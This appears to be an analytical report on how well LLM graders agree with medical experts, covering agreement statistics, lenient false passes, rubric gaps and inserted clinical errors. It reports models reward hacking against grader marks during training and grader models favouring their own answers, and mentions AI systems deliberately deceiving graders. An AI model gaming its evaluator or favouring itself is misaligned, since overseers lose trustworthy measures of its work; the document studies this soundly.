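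A grader and an expert could easily make the same errors. An ambiguous criterion or a confident but mistaken reply may mislead both a physician and a language model. Tuning a grader on experts' marks makes shared errors more likely. Experts can also share errors with each other, and their agreement then overstates their accuracy.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, point out that measures such as Krippendorff's alpha were designed for people, whose mistakes are often random. A model's mistakes tend to be systematic. On one dataset, repeated runs of a model agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.96, but the model's majority verdict agreed with the human majority at only 0.72. Running such a grader more times would correct few of its errors.

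Agreement data alone can't show how many errors are shared. Counting them requires items whose correct marks are known some other way, such as the proofs in which Ospanov and colleagues planted errors.

### How the standard changes the result

The next table compares the grader that is right on 85% of the items with one that tosses a coin. The experts are also right 85% of the time, and all errors are independent.

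| Standard | Grader that is 85% accurate | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 74.5% | 50% |
| Majority of three experts | 81% | 50% |
| Majority of five experts | 83% | 50% |
| The correct mark | 85% | 50% |
| At least one of four experts | 92% | 74% |

The grader's accuracy is the same in every row. Agreement rises with the size of the majority because a larger majority is more often right. In the last row, it rises because the four experts often disagree, so either mark matches at least one of them.

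*A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025) reports agreement by several of these standards. GPT-4 and four medical experts each compared 246 pairs of summaries by Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, choosing the better one or calling a tie. GPT-4 matched at least one expert on 83% of the pairs but matched the majority on only about 51%. Its agreement with individual experts ranged from 37% to 51%.

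Matching at least one of the four experts on 83% of the pairs is much less impressive than it sounds. All four experts made the same choice on only 19% of the pairs, so on the other 81%, at least two of the three options matched an expert. The published agreement rates imply that a grader choosing at random would have matched at least one expert on between 60% and 76% of the pairs.

Even GPT-4's 51% agreement with the experts' majority verdict is weak evidence that it grades well. That verdict was a tie on about 49% of the pairs, counting evenly split votes as ties. A grader that always answered "tie" would therefore have matched it almost as often as GPT-4 did, and at least as often on three of the study's five datasets. The experts also agreed little with each other, with kappas that averaged between 0.04 and 0.24 depending on the dataset, so matching their level of agreement shows little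 about whether a grader is good enough.

Averaging many experts' scores can have a larger effect than taking a majority. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts gave scores from 1 to 5, and the average rank correlation between pairs of experts was only 0.158. The grader's correlation with the experts' mean score was substantially higher, which the paper interprets as closer alignment than experts have with each other. But the grader should have to beat a correlation of about 0.34, which is what an expert no better than the rest would have with the mean of the other 15.

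*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows the same problem with five graders and three human raters. On the quality of answers to cultural questions, the graders seemed to do better than people when the study compared graders with the raters' mean but raters with each other. When it compared graders with individual raters instead, people did better, with an average correlation of 0.474 between two people and 0.418 between a grader and a person.

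A majority rating can also be less independent than it seems. One of the three raters in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) was the author, who agreed very closely with one of the two independent clinicians, so the majority rating mostly matched the author's. The study uses each independent clinician's ratings as a main standard and the majority rating as a secondary one.

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* handles the choice of standard well. It compares each of seven physicians with the majority of the other six, and the jury with the majority of all seven. The jury's kappa was higher than the average physician's by 15 points for summaries from one AI system (95% confidence interval −1 to 29) and by 2 points for summaries from a second (−11 to 15).

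The team had decided beforehand that the jury could be up to 10 points worse and still count as "non-inferior". They report p < 0.001 for both systems, but the second p-value is hard to reconcile with an interval that extends to −11, and roughly 0.03 to 0.04 would fit better. With 30 patients and 90 facts per system, the jury looks about as good as one physician, but there isn't enough data to show that it is better.

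### Why physicians disagree in HealthBench

The value of matching expert–expert agreement also depends on why experts disagree. A benchmark can correct for some physicians being stricter than others, and someone can rewrite a badly worded criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas estimated how much each explanation contributes to disagreement in HealthBench, where physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

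They first divided the variation in the marks (met or not met) into three parts. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4%, differences between criteria for 15.8% and everything else for 81.8%. How strict a physician is therefore matters little. The 2.4% corresponds to a typical difference of about 7 percentage points between a physician's tendency to mark criteria as met and the average. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points.

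The remaining 81.8% of the variance, which Borgohain and Mariathas describe as noise, also includes real differences between replies that both physicians recognised. Their model has no separate term for the case, but the two sources can be roughly separated. Two physicians disagree about 22% of the time, and half of that, 0.11, is the variance between marks on the same case. This is about 61% of the total variance of 0.18, including the 2.4% from strictness. About 58 of the 81.8 points are therefore other disagreement, and the remaining 23 or so are differences between cases.

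Next, Borgohain and Mariathas looked at uncertainty in the conversations themselves, which physicians had labelled in a separate process. The labels covered 8,526 cases.

| Type of conversation | Cases with disagreement | Odds of disagreement, relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

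Surprisingly, genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Perhaps physicians readily agree that a good reply should acknowledge it. But when the user leaves out something important, one physician may expect the reply to ask for it while another accepts general advice.

Writing conversations with fewer gaps might reduce disagreement, but the comparison doesn't prove that it would. Conversations with missing information may also differ from the rest in other ways, and the three labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the remaining variation may be chance. No physician in HealthBench marked the same case twice, so the data can't show how often physicians would contradict themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same breast biopsy twice repeated a diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time.

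When a conversation has no uncertainty, physicians agree about 87% of the time, and a grader at parity would be wrong on about 7% of cases. When context is missing, they agree 72% of the time, and a grader at parity would be wrong on about 17%. Adding more vague questions to a benchmark can therefore make parity easier to reach without any improvement in the grader.

### Contested items and clear errors

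Matching expert–expert agreement is still a sensible requirement when the grader replaces one expert. If one physician would otherwise mark each reply in a benchmark, using an equally accurate grader makes the results no worse on average. When there is no single correct answer, as when two professionals prefer different layouts, agreeing with experts as often as they agree with each other may be the most we can expect of a grader.

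Some graders meet this requirement on a fair test. For *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from 340 law exams, three legal experts marked 50 answers. For each expert in turn, a jury of models came closer than that expert to the mean score of the other two on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers. The jury passed the alternative annotator test against all three experts, even with the tolerance set to zero. Combining several models' scores gives the jury an advantage over a single person, but users of the benchmark would have the same advantage.

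A grader can also be useful even if it agrees with experts less often than they agree with each other. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), two people compared two AI systems' answers to 120 questions about health check-ups. They made the same choice on 110, and the graders matched them less often. But the graders preferred one system on 65% to 72% of the questions, and the two people preferred it on 67% and 68%, so the graders and the people would have led to the same conclusion about which system was better.

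The more serious objection is that a grader can match expert–expert agreement by doing better than an expert on contested items and worse on clear ones. Suppose that every expert gives the same mark on 60 clear items out of 100. On the other 40, 80% of experts prefer one mark and 20% prefer the other, so two experts agree 68% of the time. A grader that always chooses the more popular mark agrees with an expert on 80% of these contested items. It can then get about five of the clear items wrong and still match expert–expert agreement overall.

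| | Clear items (60) | Contested items (40) | All items (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts agree on | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| The grader and an expert agree on | 55 | 32 | 87 |

No expert would have made those five errors, and they may be the ones that matter most.

Elangovan and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. Five people labelled each of about 10,000 sentence pairs by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Overall, Claude 3 Sonnet agreed with the majority label slightly more (alpha 0.72) than the people agreed with each other (0.70). But on the 58% of pairs where all five people agreed, the model gave a different answer 11% of the time. On another dataset the figure was 20%.

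Elangovan and colleagues contrast the model's alpha of 0.83 on the unanimous pairs with the people's 1.00. That comparison is unfair, because choosing only unanimous pairs guarantees the people a perfect figure, and a sixth person would sometimes have disagreed with the other five too. But the model contradicted five unanimous people on one pair in nine, so it is making some clear mistakes, which the overall comparison did not show. Their advice to report agreement separately for items on which people agreed and items on which they disagreed is sound and takes almost no extra work.

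It would be particularly useful for HealthBench, where 94% of the cases have exactly two physicians. When the two disagree, any mark matches exactly one of them, so these cases can't distinguish a good grader from one that guesses at random. A grader that agreed with physicians as often as they agree with each other would match each physician on about half of the split cases and would have to contradict both on roughly 14% of the cases where they agreed. A third physician of the same accuracy would contradict both about as often. Some of these contradictions would be on borderline cases where the two physicians happened to agree, and others would be mistakes by the grader.

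*CLExEval* (2026) looks for plain mistakes more directly. It collects 142 outputs that experts had given very low scores and counts how many each grader passes when the prompt includes the correct diagnosis. A check on HealthBench could start with the existing marks. Physicians were unanimous on about 22,900 cases, and a grader at parity would contradict them on roughly 3,300 of these. A few physicians could review a sample of those contradictions.

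## Errors that a single agreement figure hides

If a grader agrees with experts on 80% of items, its disagreements on the other 20% might be random, or nearly all of them might involve bad answers that the grader passed, answers by one model, or one safety criterion. The marks collected for a validation are often enough to tell these cases apart, but only if researchers break the agreement figure down by type of error, model and criterion.

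### False passes and false fails

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* tests whether models notice that a patient has left something out. It cuts off the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. A reply passes if it acknowledges the gap, expresses uncertainty or asks a question, and fails if it gives a confident answer. Two independent clinicians and four automated graders marked a sample of 50 replies. The stricter clinician passed 52% and the other passed 70%. The table shows how many percentage points more or fewer each grader passed, with 95% confidence intervals.

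| Grader | Replies passed | Compared with the stricter clinician | Compared with the other clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | +32 (18 to 46) | +14 (4 to 26) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | +28 (13 to 42) | +10 (−2 to 22) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | +20 (6 to 35) | +2 (−13 to 18) |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | +14 (2 to 27) | −4 (−18 to 9) |

All four graders were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician. The other clinician was also more lenient, by 18 points, which weakens this as evidence against the graders. The two clinicians may have disagreed about when a model should ask questions before it advises. Grok's pass rate was between the two clinicians' rates, and Gemini's was close to the more lenient clinician's. GPT-5.5 is the clearest case of leniency because it passed significantly more replies than either clinician.

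GPT-5.5 agreed with the stricter clinician on 64% of the replies and with the other on 78%, an average of 71%. The clinicians agreed with each other on 74%, so by the usual standard GPT-5.5 is nearly as good as a clinician. These figures barely reveal that 26 of its 29 disagreements with the clinicians were false passes.

Most grading errors also seem to have been false passes in a study of Brazilian university entrance exams. For *BLUEX v2*, Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026) used Sabiá-4, a Brazilian language model, to mark written answers criterion by criterion. Two independent reviewers marked 200 criteria in five models' answers to 11 questions. The reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5% (kappa 0.82), while Sabiá-4 agreed with one on 89.5% (kappa 0.69) and with the other on 87% (kappa 0.64). Santos and colleagues, who report that false passes were the majority of errors, consider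 slight leniency preferable to strictness in a benchmark meant for ranking models.

The published figures don't include the counts, but they allow a partial reconstruction. When three markers choose between two marks and aren't unanimous, exactly one disagrees with the other two. The agreement rates imply that this was the grader, Sabiá-4, on 18 criteria, one reviewer on 8 and the other on 3. Sabiá-4 therefore contradicted both reviewers on 18 of the 189 criteria on which they agreed, or about one in ten.

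The direction of the errors is harder to recover. Working backwards from the kappas shows how unevenly each marker's marks were split between "met" and "not met", but not which was more common, because either possibility fits the published figures equally well.

| Criteria marked met, out of 200 | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Sabiá-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If most criteria were not met | about 33 | about 42 | about 52 |
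| If most criteria were met | about 167 | about 158 | about 148 |

About 20 of Sabiá-4's 21 disagreements with Reviewer 1 were false passes if most criteria were not met, or false fails if most were. The paper reports that Sabiá-4 was lenient, which requires the reviewers to have credited the answers with only about a fifth of the criteria. But the 21 models in the full benchmark earned between 42% and 91% of the available points, so either the sampled answers were unusually poor or the paper has the direction backwards. A table counting the four combinations of pass and fail from Sabiá-4 and Reviewer 1 would show which.

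Automated graders can be too lenient or too strict, so the direction of their error has to be measured each time. Graders inflated scores for olympiad proofs, but all nine candidate graders for the Japanese health benchmark were too strict. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that talk to patients, the graders also tended to score lower than clinicians on five of six dimensions, all except task completion.

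### Why adding graders did not help

Researchers often combine several graders to correct for the errors of one. The missing-information study tried several ways of combining its four graders. The table compares these combinations with the single graders, counting false passes and false fails against the stricter clinician's marks.

| Rule for passing a reply | False passes | False fails | Kappa, stricter clinician | Kappa, other clinician |
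|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 17 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 16 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash alone | 12 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 alone | 9 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| At least two of the four | 16 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| At least three of the four | 12 | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| All four | 8 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.38 |

A majority vote can correct one grader's mistake if the others avoid it, but here most graders often made the same mistake. On average, they passed 56% of the 24 replies that the stricter clinician failed.

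The errors also overlapped more than chance would predict. All four graders passed the same 8 of the 24 failed replies, compared with about 2 if they had erred independently. Each grader comes from a different company, so using models from several developers didn't remove the shared errors.

Requiring all four graders to pass a reply gave the highest kappa with the stricter clinician, but this rule mostly made the panel stricter. With the other clinician, it did worse than Grok alone. The confidence intervals overlap too much to show which rule is best, but the results give a reason to doubt that a larger panel is automatically more accurate.

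The graders' agreement with each other was also misleading because it was highest where they were much more lenient than people. The physician who ran the study classified the cut-off messages by whether they still contained enough information for an answer. For those that didn't, which the study was designed to test, the four graders were unanimous on 88% of replies, but their pass rate was 27 percentage points higher than the human majority's. For administrative tasks, such as rewriting a text, they were unanimous on only 56% of replies, and the gap was 3 points. These subgroups are small, and the administrative one has only eight replies with human marks.

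Combining graders added little in a larger medical study as well. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, compared 64 possible panels of one, three, five or seven models. The best panel reached a kappa of 0.695, while Gemini 3 Flash alone reached 0.694. The comparison should have favoured the panels, because the study chose the best one on the same 200 questions it used to measure agreement.

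*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports a more favourable result for juries. Its jury agreed with the original expert panels more closely than a second human panel did. But the second panel rescored only 30 cases, compared with the jury's 300, and a comparison with humans doesn't show whether the jury was better than its best member.

### Differences between criteria

Automated graders may agree closely with experts on whether an answer mentions a drug but hardly at all on whether its advice is safe. According to Bokov and colleagues, a 2026 study by Williams and colleagues compared five automated graders with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best grader reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some criteria, and combining the graders into a jury improved agreement only slightly.

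*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested LLM graders on replies to users with signs of psychosis. A jury of Gemini, Qwen and Kimi reached a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, about the same as Gemini alone (0.75). But the jury's kappa on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 for "Embellishes", which presumably covers replies that add to a delusion, to 0.97 for "No Referral".

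Graders can fairly easily see whether a reply refers someone to professional help. Deciding whether it builds on a false belief takes more interpretation, and building on a false belief may well be the more dangerous failure. Anyone using the jury to measure how often chatbots build on false beliefs would be relying on the criterion with a kappa of 0.34, not the overall 0.74. Some of the difference could come from how often each behaviour occurred.

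A grader can also ignore a category altogether. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tests whether models give in to patients in simulated emergency consultations. Two clinicians and a panel of three graders labelled 95 conversations. The panel's kappa with the two clinicians on whether the model gave in was 0.96 and 0.94, and the clinicians' kappa with each other was 0.94.

But one clinician labelled 5 conversations as "avoidance" and the other labelled 10, while the panel never used that label. The panel labelled 53 conversations as appropriate rejections, compared with the clinicians' 47 and 42, so it probably counted most of the evasive replies as proper refusals. That would not change the study's main result, but it would matter a lot to anyone using the same panel to find out whether models refuse clearly or just avoid the question.

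In PatientAgentBench, automated graders and clinicians agreed least on clinical safety, one of six dimensions scored. The graders came within one point of the clinicians on 79% of safety scores, compared with up to 93% on the other dimensions. Averaging the six would give safety, arguably the most important, only a sixth of the weight.

Bokov and colleagues wrote their grader a separate instruction for each of nine criteria, improved each one using physicians' scores on 80 cases, and kept 30 cases back for checking. They measured error separately for each criterion, so good agreement on factual accuracy couldn't make up for poor agreement on safety.

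### Differences between the models that wrote the answers

An overall agreement figure can also hide a grader's preference for one model's answers. Philipp and colleagues built the MedQADE benchmark from 3,800 German fill-in-the-blank questions for medical students. Five small or mid-sized models answered every question, and ten physicians shared the task of marking the answers correct or incorrect. The same five models and four others then served as graders. The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus, while a single physician averaged 0.709 with the consensus of the other nine.

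The team checked for favouritism by comparing each model's marks for its own answers with the marks that graders from other model families gave the same answers. Four of the five models passed more of their own answers than the outside graders did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. Qwen3-4B passed 4 points fewer. Models also favoured answers from other models in the same family in five of six comparisons, by 4 to 12 points. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was 6 points harsher on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

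Biases of this size could change a ranking. The physicians marked 66% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correct and 57% of GPT-5 Nano's. GPT-5 Nano was one of the four models that favoured their own answers, so a benchmark that used it as the only grader could shrink or reverse Gemini's lead.

However, the comparison doesn't fully separate favouritism from leniency. A model that grades everyone's answers too leniently will also pass too many of its own. Comparing marks on identical answers controls for the quality of the answers, but not for how strict each grader is.

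The missing-information study corrected for how lenient each grader was in general. GPT-5.5 passed 86% of its own replies, while the other three graders passed an average of 70% of them, a gap of 16 points. But GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient grader of other models' replies, and correcting for that reduced the gap to 11 points. Grok's pass rate for its own replies was 5 points lower than the other graders' rate for them, but Grok was a strict grader in general, and after the correction it favoured itself by 4 points.

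Across all four models, the remaining preference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the test compared the true pairing of models and graders with all 24 possible pairings, so it could not have produced a lower p-value. For GPT-5.5 alone, the confidence interval included zero. Because the data include only one model from each company, they can't show whether a grader favours its developer's models or a writing style like its own.

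The choice of grader still changed the ranking. When GPT-5.5 was the only grader, it marked its own replies as overconfident in 14% of cases and came second of the four models. With the other three graders, its rate was 30% and it came third, behind Grok. Dropping any one grader from the full panel did not change the order. A mixed panel can therefore dilute favouritism, even if it does little about leniency that all its members share.

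Neither study checked this favouritism directly against experts. MedQADE has physicians' marks for nearly all 19,000 answers, so subtracting the physicians' score for each model from each grader's score would show which graders were too generous to which models. The German law study found signs of a related problem, as its grader did worse on AI-written solutions than on human ones, and GDPval's grader was less reliable on OpenAI's own capable models.

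The quality of the answers also affects the statistics, even when people do the marking. In the MedQADE sample that all ten physicians marked, Gemma 3 4B, one of the weakest models, got only 14% of its answers right. Pairs of physicians agreed on 89.1% of its answers, with a kappa of 0.62. For the larger Gemma 3 27B, which was right much more often, they agreed on 82.9%, but kappa was higher, at 0.66. A grader that marked every Gemma 3 4B answer as wrong would have matched the consensus on about 86% of them.

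### Declining to give a mark

In MedQADE, both the physicians and the automated graders could decline to mark an answer if they lacked the expertise. The typical physician declined 2.7% of the time on the easiest questions and 13.7% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two graders whose marks were closest to the physicians', never declined in 19,000 marks each.

Kappa doesn't reflect this difference because Philipp and colleagues excluded declined marks from it. The physicians' kappa covers only the answers they felt able to judge, while Gemini's covers every answer, which if anything makes the comparison slightly unfair to Gemini. But when a physician declines to mark an answer, the researchers learn that it needs a specialist, and a grader that always gives a mark doesn't provide that warning.

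More frequent abstention wouldn't necessarily help. The two weakest graders, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, abstained most often (6.4% and 4.2%), but hardly more on hard questions than on easy ones. An abstention is useful only if the grader would probably have got the mark wrong. To test that, researchers could require a provisional mark with each abstention, then check whether those marks were wrong more often than the rest.

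### What counts as agreement

For *MedCaseAgent*, five clinicians and an automated grader scored AI-written case reports on a ten-point scale. The team counted two scores as agreeing if they were no more than two points apart, so a 6 agreed with an 8. They also calculated quadratic-weighted kappa on the same 30 pairs of scores.

| Dimension | Within two points | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 23 of 30 (77%) | 0.74 |
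| Clinical coherence | 24 of 30 (80%) | 0.76 |
| Omissions | 26 of 30 (87%) | 0.69 |
| Citation accuracy | 24 of 30 (80%) | 0.73 |

Omissions had the highest agreement rate but the lowest weighted kappa, probably because the scores for omissions varied less. Two people picking scores at random between 6 and 10 would be within two points of each other 76% of the time, about as often as the grader and clinicians were on factuality.

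The weighted kappas show that the real scores were much better than random. They are stricter and more reassuring than the 77% figure, which would be weak evidence by itself under such a loose rule. The paper doesn't give the rate of exact matches, which could be far lower.

The sample is also small. For factuality, 23 of 30 pairs gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 59% to 88%, which is too narrow because the pairs come from only ten cases.

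### Altered inputs

Agreement on ordinary items may not carry over to items with small changes. In the review by Li and colleagues, one grader's kappa with human annotators fell from 0.78 to 0.24 on altered medical concepts. If the two possible marks were equally common, raw agreement would have fallen from 89% to 62%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

Another possibility is that the grader made few mistakes overall but missed most of the rare acceptable items. Altering a concept often makes it wrong, so the annotators may have rejected most of the altered ones. If they and the grader each rejected 90%, a kappa of 0.24 would correspond to raw agreement of 86%. We can't tell from the kappa alone which of these happened.

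A sample that mixes altered and unaltered items could easily hide the fall in agreement to 62%. If that fall were real and one item in ten were altered, overall agreement would still be about 86%.

### Breakdowns to look for

The most useful addition to an agreement figure is a confusion table, which counts each combination of marks. The table below compares GPT-5.5's marks with those of the stricter clinician in the missing-information study.

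| | GPT-5.5: pass | GPT-5.5: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician: pass | 25 | 1 |
| Clinician: fail | 17 | 7 |

Readers can calculate raw agreement (64%), kappa (0.26) and macro F1 from these four numbers. They can also see that GPT-5.5 passed 71% of the replies that the clinician failed and failed only 4% of those the clinician passed.

Each criterion should have its own table that includes how often experts marked it as failed. A kappa based on three failures gives almost no evidence of whether the grader can recognise a failure. Failures on safety criteria are often rare in an ordinary sample, so researchers may have to deliberately add more answers that fail these criteria.

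The most useful number is the grader's average score minus the experts', calculated separately for each model that wrote answers. If that difference is 10 points higher for one model than for another, the gap between their grader scores will be off by 10 points, which is more than the lead of many top models.

Each of these figures needs a confidence interval, and the intervals widen when the sample is split into smaller groups. To estimate within about 10 percentage points how often a grader passes criteria that experts failed, researchers need up to 100 such criteria. If experts pass 77% of criteria, as in HealthBench, collecting 100 failed ones takes about 430 expert marks, and as many again for each model or criterion that researchers want to examine separately.

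The interval should also reflect the number of separate cases. The 200 marks in the Brazilian study came from answers to only 11 questions, so a grader that misunderstood one question could have repeated the same mistake on all five models' answers. Resampling whole questions instead of single marks accounts for this.

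## What the validations did not test

A confusion table shows how a grader marked one sample of answers. It can't show how the grader will mark answers from a model trained to get high marks from it, or answers with mistakes the rubric doesn't cover. It also can't show whether the marks will stay reliable after an update, or whether following a highly marked answer would help anyone.

### Models trained on a grader's marks

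Developers use automated graders to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a grader marks them, and training makes the answers with high marks more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model's marks rise but its work doesn't improve. Validations give little warning of reward hacking because they normally use answers that weren't produced to get high marks from the grader.

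A grader with a low error rate can still be wrong about most of the answers it passes. Suppose 4% of a model's answers to a hard question are correct, and the grader passes all of them and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it passes 40 correct ones and 48 wrong ones. It grades 95% of the answers correctly, but 55% of those it passes are wrong.

Training can have the same effect on easier questions. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct at the start, and the grader passes 90% of those. The other 80% are wrong. One in twenty of these (4% of all answers) always passes, and the rest (76%) always fail. Each round of training makes every kind of answer more or less common in proportion to how often it passed.

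| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Wrong answers that pass | Wrong answers that fail | Share the grader passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% | 76% | 22% |
| 1 | 82% | 18% | 0% | 92% |
| 10 | 64% | 36% | 0% | 94% |
| 20 | 38% | 62% | 0% | 96% |

The first round raises both the grader's scores and the share of correct answers. After that, the scores keep rising while the share of correct answers falls, and by the sixteenth round most answers are wrong. A validation before training would have found 94% agreement. Real training is more complicated, partly because models also learn to write answers unlike any they wrote before, but two experiments in 2026 produced a similar pattern.

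In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues trained small open models on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini marking the answers. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 also marked the model's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of 1,000 prompts. Both graders' scores rose at first. For the largest model, the scores Sonnet gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, Sonnet's scores fell by about 22 points from their peak.

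GPT-4o-mini may be more lenient than Sonnet, which could explain the gap between their scores, but a fixed difference in leniency can't make one grader's scores fall while the other's rise. Sonnet could have been unusually harsh on the style the model picked up in training, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two curves can't rule this out.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared training on marks from a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with training on marks from a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 was the reference. Every 25 steps, the team calculated what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the training grader, weighted by points, all three panel models rejected.

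| Subject and training grader | Before training: criteria wrongly passed, out of all criteria | During training: newly passed criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |

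The two columns have different denominators, so the difference between 10.3% and 39% is not an increase. Newly passed criteria also include many borderline ones, whose marks can change by chance, so the share of mistakes among them should be fairly high even at the start. The rise to 65% is more informative, although it could be partly because real improvements had run out, leaving mostly mistakes among the new passes.

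Scores on HealthBench suggest that training with the weak grader eventually made the medical model worse. The scores peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With the strong grader, they kept rising until the end of training.

A better grader therefore reduced the problem but did not remove it. Yang and colleagues also tried a cheaper remedy, leaving out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step so that the same criteria would not earn points each time. On the science questions, Sonnet's scores still fell after their peak, but by 16 to 18 points instead of 21.5.

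Both studies used language models as the reference, so neither shows how far the training grader's marks had drifted from experts' marks. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with human graders in medicine and science (macro F1 of 0.79 to 0.81), but they acknowledge that the panel may share weaknesses with the training graders. If it does, more than 65% of the new passes could be mistakes. Experts could check this by marking a few hundred answers from late in training.

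People and AI systems can also deceive graders deliberately. JudgeEval doesn't include adversarial submissions, and Starace and colleagues ask for future work that tests graders on them.

### Mistakes that the rubric doesn't mention

A more accurate grader can't make up for a rubric that leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original medical model with the version trained on the stronger grader's marks. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

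A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. A model could therefore gain points by adding material, and the trained model's answers did become longer and contain more false claims. However, language models also gave the verdicts made without a rubric, and physicians might penalize the extra length less.

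*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether medical rubrics catch clinical errors. OpenAI's o3 answered questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. A second model, which didn't see the rubric, then inserted one error into each answer and changed nothing else. The 13 types of error included a wrong dose, a missed contraindication and advice to wait when the patient needed care. The team scored both versions of each answer with its benchmark's own rubric and grader.

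On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. The team summarised the results with a measure called paired AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} = \text{share of pairs the original wins} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{share of ties}$$

A rubric that can't distinguish the original from the version with the error gets 0.5. HealthBench reached 0.599, which means the original scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than the version with the error. HealthBench Professional, which has much shorter rubrics, was close to 0.5.

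Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, checked 117 of the HealthBench pairs. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care. They agreed strongly about wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, yet these were among the errors the rubrics detected least well.

Changing the grader made little difference, and ties were still the most common result when Gemini 3.1 Pro or GLM 5.2 marked the HealthBench answers. An answer that recommends a dangerous dose of paracetamol still meets a criterion that only requires it to recommend paracetamol, whether a physician or a language model marks it.

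*RubricRobustness* reports that graders reliably lowered an answer's score when researchers reversed the meaning of statements in it, but often failed to when researchers added irrelevant text. The graders probably handled reversed statements better than changed doses or irrelevant text because of what the rubrics cover. Reversing several statements is likely to change at least one fact that a criterion checks, but changing a single dose often isn't, and few rubrics penalize irrelevant text.

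Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to add a criterion for each of the 13 types of error, although nobody can list every type in advance outside an experiment. With these criteria, the grader caught 91% of the fabricated evidence and 62% of the treatment errors, but it also flagged genuine studies as fabricated, particularly those published after its training data ended.

The second remedy was to check each claim in an answer against search results. On 380 pairs with tied scores, this caught about 78% of the inserted errors, including many wrong doses. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been right, since nobody had verified that the original answers were error-free.

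The experiment shows that a high HealthBench score is poor evidence that an answer contains no dangerous mistake. It can't show how often the scores fail to reflect errors in practice, because models' natural mistakes may differ in kind from the inserted ones.

### Criteria from another health system

A criterion can also be wrong for the place where researchers use it. Hisada and colleagues compared their physician-adapted Japanese rubrics with a machine translation of the original HealthBench rubrics. The choice of rubrics made little difference to the ranking of 18 models. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.817, so about 14 of the 153 pairs of models changed order.

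Many individual marks did change. In 44 cases, the conversation was identical in both versions, so the team could mark the same answers against both rubrics. The marks differed on 17.7% of the criteria with altered wording. Some of this was noise, because re-grading also changed 7.3% of the marks on criteria with identical wording. The alterations therefore changed roughly one mark in ten. The marks differed on 25.5% of the criteria altered specifically for Japan.

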